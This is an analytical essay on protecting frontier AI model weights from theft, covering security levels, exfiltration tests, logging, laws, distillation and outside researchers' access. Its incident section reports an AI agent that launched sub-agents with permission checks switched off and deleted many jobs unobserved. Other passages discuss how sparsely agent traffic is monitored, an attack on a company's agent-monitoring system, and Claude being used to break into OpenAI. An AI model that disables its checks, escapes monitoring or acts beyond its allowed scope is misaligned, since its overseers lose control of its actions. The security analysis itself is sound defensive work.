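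Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also favours controls on hardware. He argues that restricting weights pushes people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and that countries without large data centres depend on open models. He would let weights circulate and build safeguards into the chips that run them, overseen by an international body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA. But his own evidence shows that governments can lose track of many chips. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months, which is more than 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. A company has an easier task than a government because it only has to account for the chips in its own buildings.

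Keeping weights in few places helps for a similar reason. An inspector monitoring how a model is used has to see every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining the weights to the data center where the developer trained them and perhaps a few others. Those sites would work somewhat like material balance areas. The inspector would also need proof that insiders had not taken the weights elsewhere, and counting what is at the sites cannot provide it.

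### Weights as a "fissile core"

Arguello, in a paper for the nuclear security organisation NPSGlobal, calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. She sees them as the core danger in AI, just as fissile material is the core danger in a nuclear weapon, so she argues for guarding them rather than publishing them. She also argues that AI policy has concentrated on preventing accidents and neglected deliberate misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues for keeping weights secret from terrorists and other rogue actors.

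The comparison works well for effort. Baker points out that getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Training a leading model is likewise much harder than running one. But stealing weights is more like stealing a bomb's design than its plutonium. Soviet spies obtained design information from Los Alamos during the Second World War, and no inventory of the laboratory's plutonium could have revealed the theft.

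AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison on three grounds. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Second, AI has no ingredient like plutonium that a few countries can withhold from the rest. Advanced chips come closest, but people smuggle them, competitors will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article concedes that superintelligence might change this last point but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. It favors governing AI through standards bodies and existing regulators over creating an "IAEA for AI".

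Klyman and Piliero accept that nuclear technology and AI both need scarce physical inputs. But they think peaceful nuclear work is easier to separate from military work than helpful AI is from harmful AI, because the same model that designs medicines could help design a poison. A model can also cross a border as a file, which is harder to notice than moving a reactor or a team of scientists. Private companies dominate AI development, and built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would put less effort into containing AI and more into agreements on how countries may use it, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made on encounters between their navies.

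Most of these objections apply to using nuclear treaties as a model for stopping the spread of AI between countries. They do not apply to a company that adopts the two-person rule or stores its encryption keys separately from the encrypted files, since it can do both without other countries' cooperation. But the point about ingredients limits what a company gains by locking up its weights. A country with no source of plutonium or enriched uranium cannot build a bomb, whereas a competitor that fails to steal a model can train its own. Custody of weights therefore helps a company keep its lead only until others catch up.

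If the value of AI rises gradually, as AI Frontiers argues, custody also gets easier in one respect, because a model loses much of its value to a thief once equally capable ones are freely available. The company can then stop treating it as a covered model and have its custodians focus on newer ones. Plutonium made in the 1960s is still dangerous, so a plant has to guard every kilogram it has ever produced. But the IAEA can leave its threshold at 8 kg for decades, while an AI company has to keep reviewing its own.

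## Checking whether weights are secure, and how the companies rate

A company that keeps a list of covered models also has to know whether their protection works. The absence of any known theft is weak evidence, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. An assessor has to examine the protection directly by taking inventory of what needs protection, reading the records, visiting the buildings and trying to get past the defences.

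### Counting copies and people

The company's own inventory is a starting point, but an assessor needs some idea of how much it leaves out. One way is to have two teams search for copies of the weights separately and then compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds 90 copies, the second finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The second team found 72 of the first team's 90, or 80 per cent, so its 80 copies are probably about 80 per cent of the total:

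N ≈ (90 × 80) / 72 = 100

Together the teams found 98 different copies, so about two are still missing. If only 48 copies were on both lists, the estimated total would rise to 150. The teams would have found 122, and about 28 would be missing.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is about equally easy to find. If both teams use the same software, they will miss the same converted files, and their lists will overlap too much. Neither team can find a copy that has already left the company.

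Software can work out the permissions of every account, but the number of people with direct access depends on who is included. A company may truthfully report that 50 people can read the weights and leave out 30 administrators who could give themselves access. The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts was partly about whether "sophisticated insider" meant 100 people or 3,000. An assessor should therefore publish the definition with the number, and repeat the count every few months to see whether exceptions are accumulating. A low count doesn't show whether the people with access are honest.

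### Trying to take something out

In a test removal, the company stores a model-sized file of random numbers as if it were a checkpoint. Two or three executives authorise the test and tell nobody else. A tester with an ordinary researcher's permissions tries to move the file off the site. The assessor records when the first alarm goes off, when somebody reads it and when the transfer stops.

These times mean little without the outbound cap. If the security team takes six hours to stop a transfer running at 1 MB per second, 21.6 GB will have left. That is about 2 per cent of a 1 TB model, or about 22 per cent if the model has been shrunk to a tenth of its size.

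A company learns more from a test when the file gets out, which reveals a real weakness, than when staff stop it. If staff stop all 20 attempts in a series, they could still be missing up to 14 per cent of attempts like those, because a team with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰). Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. The result also covers only the routes the testers tried, and staff who expect a test will watch more closely than usual.

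### Reading the grants and the logs

Besides matching key releases to approved jobs, an assessor can look for grants that never expired and for approvals made too quickly for the approver to have read the requests, such as 40 in ten minutes.

Activity that was never logged is harder to assess. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes several cases of it. None was a theft of weights, but an assessor who relied on the company's records would have missed them all.

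One incident involved contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of them exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. This means of access stayed open for several weeks. The incident appears to be the Mythos Preview episode that reporters uncovered in April. Anthropic contained the problem quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out from an outside tip.

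The second failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, all traffic from the companies that supply human feedback ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts this at about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who inspected that record would have seen no sign of a problem.

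In the third case, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and nobody was monitoring those either. Staff noticed only when one of the new agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

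Before reading a log's contents, an assessor should check its coverage by listing every machine that can hold weights and looking for entries from each one. If a machine has sent nothing for a month, the assessor should find out why. The assessor should also check how much of the activity is sampled. Anthropic's monitors examined only 0.2 per cent of one large category of internal AI traffic, and the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in that category. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one of an agent's next 100 requests. Releases of a vault's keys are rare enough for a person to read every entry.

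### Visiting the buildings

Cloud companies host many of the machines, so some of the evidence is on their premises. An inspector there can see whether the racks are locked and sealed, compare the entry records with the list of authorised people, and check whether technicians are escorted. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models met its security criteria in a partner's environment, and an inspector can compare such documentation with the conditions on site.

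A thief needs only one complete copy, so the arrangement is as secure as the weakest site that holds one, and the sites should not be averaged. Random visits could easily miss the weakest site, so an inspector should begin with the newest sites and those with the least experienced operators. In August, Anthropic named the spread of its models across providers of uneven security maturity as one reason that protecting weights is getting harder.

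An inspector who visits sees what the building is like on one day, but can't tell what the host's staff would do if a senior executive told them to open a rack, or whether the chips would withstand an attack in a laboratory. Hosts may also refuse to let one customer's inspector examine systems shared with other customers.

### Paying someone to break in

In September 2026 a three-person team from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for and report flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

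An attack like this provides evidence that documents cannot, because it finds a way in that the defenders did not know about. An attacker who gets into a company's systems is still several steps from reaching its weights, so the assessor and the company should agree beforehand on what counts as success. For a custody scheme, success might mean reading a decoy checkpoint in the vault.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. Five testers working for six weeks put in 30 person-weeks. RAND's standard state operation, the kind SL4 is supposed to withstand, involves 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, more than 170 times as much. Testers also cannot bribe an employee, threaten someone's family or tamper with a supplier's products, and RAND lists attacks of all three kinds. If a small team's attack fails, that is some evidence of SL3 security but almost none of SL4.

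The Hacktron case also raises doubts about older ratings. In 2024, RAND defined its attackers by the people, time and money they needed. If a good model lets three people do the work of ten, a defence that qualified for SL3 in 2024 may no longer qualify, even if nobody has weakened it.

Testers find more when the company helps them. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Testers who start with the design documents and an ordinary account skip the weeks a real intruder would need to get that far, and state attackers have that much time.

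### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates but not states. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), also places the companies at the third level or slightly below. But Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below", which would allow a much lower rating.

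Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what they would need to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their statements about the risks, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

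Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND with the standard but does not say who carried out the assessments.

The objection is fair, but it matters more for some conclusions than for others. RAND's levels are cumulative, so one missing measure is enough to show that a company has not reached a level, while showing that it has reached one requires checking every measure. Outsiders can sometimes learn from public documents, former employees or the company's own admissions that a measure is missing. But without access, they cannot match keys to approvals or test the outbound cap by sending a file. The reviews are therefore better evidence that the companies fall short of SL4 than that they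 have nearly reached SL3. The companies' actual security could be lower than their ratings if controls that look sound on paper fail in practice.

Anthropic agrees that it cannot reliably stop states, so there is little dispute that it falls short of SL4. It is less clear whether it meets SL3 or falls slightly below it. RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against insiders as well as criminals, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 protections exclude sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet every ASL-3 commitment and still not fully reach SL3. That would fit Rosen's description, although nothing published shows that the reviewers reasoned this way.

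The rating is similar to an estimate from earlier in 2026, when *Closing the AI Security Gap* described security at the leading companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The agreement may add little support for either estimate, because outsiders tend to rely on the same public documents.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's August risk report, published on the 14th, covers February to July 2026. In its appendix on weight security, Anthropic says it aims to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats as out of scope sophisticated insiders and states that chain together "zero-days", software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. Anthropic wrote that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough against these attackers for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve.

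Anthropic's admission about its own security is strong evidence, since the company has every reason to look secure. Its remark about competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic has no more access to their internal systems than it says RAND had to Anthropic's.

Besides bandwidth limits and two-person approval, the appendix lists eight controls:

- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
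- hardware security keys
- authorisation of each device
- limits on where in the cloud staff may store weights
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations.

An assessor with access could test most of the measures on the list in a few days, for example by checking whether an hourly login ends a session after an hour. Outsiders can't tell how much the list is worth without the caveats that Anthropic withheld.

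The appendix also explains why Anthropic expects securing the weights to get harder. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them will be more capable. Stealing the weights will also become more attractive by comparison once the company checks its customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers.

Anthropic's models have become more valuable to steal since it introduced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), by August 2026 the company also had an unreleased model, called Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had offered to selected customers. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still takes only ASL-3 precautions,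 when the theft of Model 2 "would be extremely bad". Withholding a model from customers reduces misuse through accounts but does not protect its weights from theft.

### What the companies promise

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that ties stricter security to more dangerous capabilities. The table gives Anthropic's position as of August 2026 and the other companies' positions as of their 2025 frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August).

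| Company | What triggers the protection | Protection promised | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or more so | Defence against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using chains of unknown flaws |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | Security controls that meet a "High" standard | None named |
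| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Roughly SL2 for most misuse risks, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it | None named, but each level implies a limit |
| Meta | A model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe | Access for a few experts, and protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | None named |
| xAI | None; applies to its critical model information | Enough security to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication |

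One test of such a promise is what finding would show that the company had broken it. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to check, because RAND published a list of measures for each security level. Precise wording doesn't guarantee strong protection, though, since SL2 is not meant to stop a crime syndicate. Anthropic names its attackers, so a successful theft by an ordinary criminal group would clearly break its promise, but if the thief had help from an insider, people would argue about how sophisticated the insider was. Meta's promise depends on what is commercially practicable, which Meta decides for itself. OpenAI describes kinds of controls but doesn't name an attacker they have to withstand, so an assessor could confirm that every control existed and still not know whether the promise was strong enough.

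Companies can also change their commitments. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes Anthropic as weakening its safety commitments in 2026 and links the change to competitive pressure. The new version requires more disclosure, which is how the public learned about the unlogged agents, but disclosure after the event doesn't commit a company to a level of security in advance.

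In November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, mainly to work on preventing models from hacking without authorisation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company could apply the same idea to weights by naming the tests it had to pass, such as stopping every attempted removal within an hour for a month, and letting someone else decide whether it had passed.

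### What the law requires

Some laws require a developer to protect its weights. Others require it to explain how it protects them, and a developer with weak security can comply with these as long as it describes that security accurately.

The European Union's AI Act belongs to the first kind. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not define "adequate", but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives some detail. A provider that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements.

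The code requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for states, and any other attackers the company should expect. The code also sets out measures much like those in this reference, including encryption, a register of every device and place where unreleased weights are stored, and tight limits on the people and software with access. Providers may use other measures that achieve the same goal. Their freedom to exclude sophisticated insiders from that goal would depend on how the European Commission interprets "insider threats". The act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

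California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly belongs to the second kind. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Developers must follow their framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a weak framework. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises SL4 and falls short has broken its framework, a risk it could have avoided by leaving SL4 out.

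From January 2027, the Illinois law will go further than California's SB 53 by requiring large developers to protect their weights. An assessor's report with counts, test results and a list of sites would be useful evidence under the Illinois and European rules. Under SB 53, it would mainly be useful for showing whether the company had done what it said.

The rules also differ on what a developer must report after a theft. A signatory of the EU code that learns of a serious security breach, including the removal of a model's weights, must send the authorities a first report within five days. Under SB 53, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it without killing or injuring anyone, that clause would not require the developer to tell California.

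## What locked weights cost and what they leave unprotected

The leading companies can't protect their weights from states, partly because the necessary hardware is missing and partly because strict custody makes researchers wait. No company wants that delay while its competitors keep working.

### Speed and security at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were worried about the company's security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic more than security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies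 "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat is a hostile state.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If so, security took considerable engineering time away from other work before any researcher had to wait for an approval.

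The complaints were mostly about code and research documents. OpenAI says the shared code repository its staff worried about does not contain model weights. So the story is better evidence of how managers choose between speed and security than of how well OpenAI guards its weights.

Published estimates of the delay are mostly qualitative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about research secrets, expect the lowest two security levels to be a minimal burden and the third to cause noticeable friction. The top two would change how the whole company works, and some of their measures, such as shielded buildings and vetted staff, take years to implement. Weights should be somewhat easier to protect at those levels, because a company can lock up a file without restricting everyone's conversations. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and that states were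 a real threat, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense to a particular company.

That depends on three quantities. Suppose a theft would cost a company L months of its lead, custody reduces the yearly chance of a theft by p, and custody slows the company's research by a fraction s. Custody then saves pL months a year on average and costs 12s months. If the company cares only about its lead, custody is worthwhile when:

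pL > 12s

If L is six months and custody cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent (all invented figures), custody saves 1.2 months a year on average. The company should then accept a slowdown of up to 10 per cent.

The slowdown applies to all of the company's research, which is a good reason to limit the strictest rules to a few models. If a tenth of the work involves a covered model and custody makes that work take 50 per cent longer, the company's work as a whole takes only about 5 per cent longer.

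### The case for public money

The formula leaves out the harm a theft does to everyone else. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies left alone will spend too little on security for this reason. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't. A rule that slowed every company equally would avoid this, though the companies could still fall behind developers in other countries.

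Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years to develop secure hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings. The government would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not pre-train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and work with private partners to run them, much as the US Department of Energy runs its national laboratories.

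The purpose is to have the option of SL5 security, whether or not anyone uses it immediately. Nevo says that creating this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is probably true of government research into tamper-proof chips, but it is less true of anything that needs the companies' own security engineers, who are already in short supply. Government ownership would also put the most capable models in buildings the state controls, so someone would have to decide what officials could do with them.

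The case for paying for a shielded data centre in advance is still strong. A company can tighten its approval rules in a week, but building the data centre takes longer, and it will be too late to start once a model clearly needs one.

### Learning from a model's answers

Even perfect custody of the weights does not stop someone from copying much of what a model can do. In distillation, a developer uses ordinary fine-tuning to train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training reduces the loss −Σ log q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the teacher's answer, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

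Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that outside researchers often use distillation too, which most people consider legitimate.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

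Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 had itself come out early that year. The general accusation does not depend on those dates, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations. China's embassy called an April White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

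Limits on outgoing data don't help here. Ten billion tokens take up about 20 GB, and the busy service in the earlier example sends that many to its customers in under 15 minutes. Recomputing a sample of the answers doesn't help either, because the answers are genuine.

The agencies also recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Altering answers carries a risk for honest customers, because a company that wrongly suspects one of them would be selling that customer worse answers without saying so.

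Distillation still gives less than theft of the weights, which yields the whole model at once. The student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal, and its developer needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. A model that stays inside the company can be distilled only through the company's own staff and agents. A training interface returns the probability of every token, which teaches a student more than plain text does, so the company should log and limit heavy use of the interface by its own accounts.

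### Research secrets

A stolen method can also help a competitor catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing (2^(12/8)) for the same result.

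"Algorithmic insights" here means new techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. An insight's value is not strongly linked to how easy it is to protect. The transformer, for instance, is a compact idea that someone could have leaked in a phone call.

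Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six apply only to insights, including overhearing staff, drawing them out in conversation and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about people, and rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs because these depend on the defender's carelessness rather than the attacker's skill.

The main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that people know only what their work requires. The five insight security levels (ISLs) make this progressively stricter:

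| Level | How staff share methods | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Informally, with teams that need them | Security training; exit procedures for staff who leave |
| ISL3 | Within named compartments, each with an access list | Labelled documents; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Within compartments separated by encryption | Shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; two people for the most sensitive material |
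| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearances; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

If the risk of exposure were 1 per cent per person per year (an invented figure), a method that 500 employees know would almost certainly be exposed within a year. If only 25 knew it, the chance would fall to 22 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁵). AsiaOne reports that anyone who could access the code in OpenAI's shared repository could see the details of many unrelated projects. The company says it now keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

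An AI assistant that can search across the whole company can undo this separation by revealing one team's secrets to another. Prosecutors allege that the engineer in the conference-room case used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

Compartments slow research in a field where researchers make progress by combining ideas, so a company should save them for methods that competitors are unlikely to find for themselves soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also accept that a company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights. Protecting the insights more strongly than the weights would make little sense, since stolen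 weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

### How much time secrecy buys

There may be little point in guarding a model's weights if anyone can soon download an equally good model. Uren (2026) makes this objection about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, that it is no longer possible to reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users.

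The gap between open and closed models is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model. The research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general ability since January.

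Open models are further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's own estimate.

Public test scores may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, and their models may then do better on those questions than on new ones.

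These figures also leave out companies' internal models, which most need custody. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from around the end of June 2026, predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. If that is right and the two gaps add up, an internal model is six to nine months ahead of any model a thief could download without stealing it, and nine to thirteen months ahead in hacking. These totals are rough because they combine one person's forecast with someone else's measurements.

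A head start of a few months can matter a great deal. AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, they could look for flaws in their software before others had access to an equally good model. Anyone who stole the weights in the first week would have had the same head start.

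Distillation may also be part of the reason the gap is short. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lead that custody protects. A company therefore gets more from each kind of security when it has both.

A short gap also makes custody easier, because the weights don't need protection for long. At 10 kB per second, a thief would need 116 days to copy out the compressed 0.1 TB file from the earlier example. By then, on Raschka's figures, the thief could probably have downloaded an equally good model elsewhere.

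The objection therefore holds for models that are already public and nearly matched by others. It is weak for a company's best internal model, and it has little bearing on sabotage, which can do harm no matter how many similar models are available.

### What outside researchers could lose

Independent researchers and auditors find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. *Model access for third-parties* argues that their access to the best models is getting worse, and suggests five causes:

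- The company never releases its best models.
- It releases them months after its own staff start using them.
- Safeguards block legitimate research.
- Prices and usage limits are too restrictive.
- Outsiders can't fine-tune the model for their own work.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments with the post's author, who expected safeguards to matter little. One said cyber safeguards had recently been a huge issue for their work on controlling AI systems. Commenters also said that OpenAI had let METR evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, while the evaluator Apollo had no such access to Claude Fable.

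Locking up weights causes few of these problems, since outsiders seldom had the weights of closed models anyway. The narrower risk is to research on the models themselves, which another commenter distinguishes from research that uses models. People who study models need to fine-tune them and examine their internals, and a company that keeps strict custody of its weights may refuse both for security reasons.

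Supervised access could meet most of this need. An outside researcher would write an analysis program and test it on an open model. The company would then review the program and run it in the weight enclave, as it would for its own interpretability researchers. The review should check only that the program could not leak weights. An independent panel should settle disputes, because otherwise a company could cite security to reject any program it expected to produce an embarrassing finding.

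The results of such a study can be very small. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model can detect when someone is testing it would commonly train a probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a number and adds the results and a constant to give a score. The activations for a million tokens take up 1.3 TB in the earlier example, but a probe for one layer with 8,192 activations needs only 8,193 numbers, or about 33 kB at four bytes each. Even under a cap of 10 kB per second, the probe could leave the enclave in just over three seconds.

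This would be slower than working with the weights directly, and the auditor would have to show the company its code. The panel could appoint a reviewer from outside the company for tests that the company should not see in advance. Outside researchers would also become targets for hackers. One commenter suggested that METR might prefer not to say what access it has, since hackers would want its credentials.

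Strict custody might improve outsiders' access in the long run. The commenter who distinguished using models from studying them expects companies to rely less on trusting their employees and to build interfaces that remain safe when an attacker has an employee's account. Once such an interface exists, letting in a smaller number of vetted outsiders adds little risk. The company could still refuse to let them in, so outsiders may need a legal right of access to the most important models, or a contract that management can't easily cancel.

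### Three models compared

Suppose a company has three models. The small one has 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download a model just as good. The public one has a trillion parameters, serves millions of customers and is three months ahead of the best open model. The internal one is the same size as the public one, but is six to nine months ahead of the best open model and writes much of the company's research code. As before, assume that custody cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points.

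| | Small model | Public model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead that a theft would cost | None | 3 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Slowdown worth accepting for that lead | None | Up to 5% | Up to 10–15% |
| Storage | Ordinary encrypted storage | Vault with a key for each checkpoint | Vault that releases keys only to attested machines in an enclave |
| Researchers' access | Direct | Training interface, with a few exceptions | Training interface and signed programs only |
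| Training runs | Normal code review | Library of approved programs; review of anything new | Two approvals for every run, and random re-runs afterwards |
| Outgoing data | No special cap | Cap just above customer demand; recomputed samples of answers | Cap of about 10 kB per second |
| Moving the weights | A manager's permission | Two people, one of them a custodian | Two custodians |
| Distillation | No special defence | Monitoring of customers, shared with other companies | Limits on heavy use by staff and agents |
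| Outside researchers | A copy of the weights | Fine-tuning through an interface | Supervised work in the enclave |
| Security to aim for | SL2 | SL3 now, then SL4 | SL4, then SL5 |

Most of the strict measures would be wasted on the small model. Its weights fill only 16 GB, so even a cap of 10 kB per second would delay a theft by less than three weeks. The company should still keep a fingerprint of the official version, because a backdoor in a small model could spread to every product that uses it. A small model trained for dangerous work, such as designing viruses, belongs in the last column despite its size.

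The public model is most exposed to copying through its answers, which outsiders can use to train their own model (distillation). Once the company has a vault, a training interface and two-person approval, it would probably do better to spend its next million dollars on detecting distillation than on a secure enclave. It still has to guard the weights, because it can close a distiller's account but can't recall a stolen file.

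Only the internal model justifies the full cost of an enclave. Any company would find a 15 per cent slowdown hard to accept, but the slowdown should be smaller if most experiments run on smaller models outside the enclave. The figures in the table count only the company's lead. A model that can automate AI research or attack power grids could do far more harm to other people than to its developer, so the public has reason to want more protection than the company would choose.

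The company should move a model to a less strict column only when open models match it in every dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability when Kimi's weights came out in November. But with open models six to seven months behind in hacking, Anthropic would have reason to guard Fable 5.1 well into 2027.
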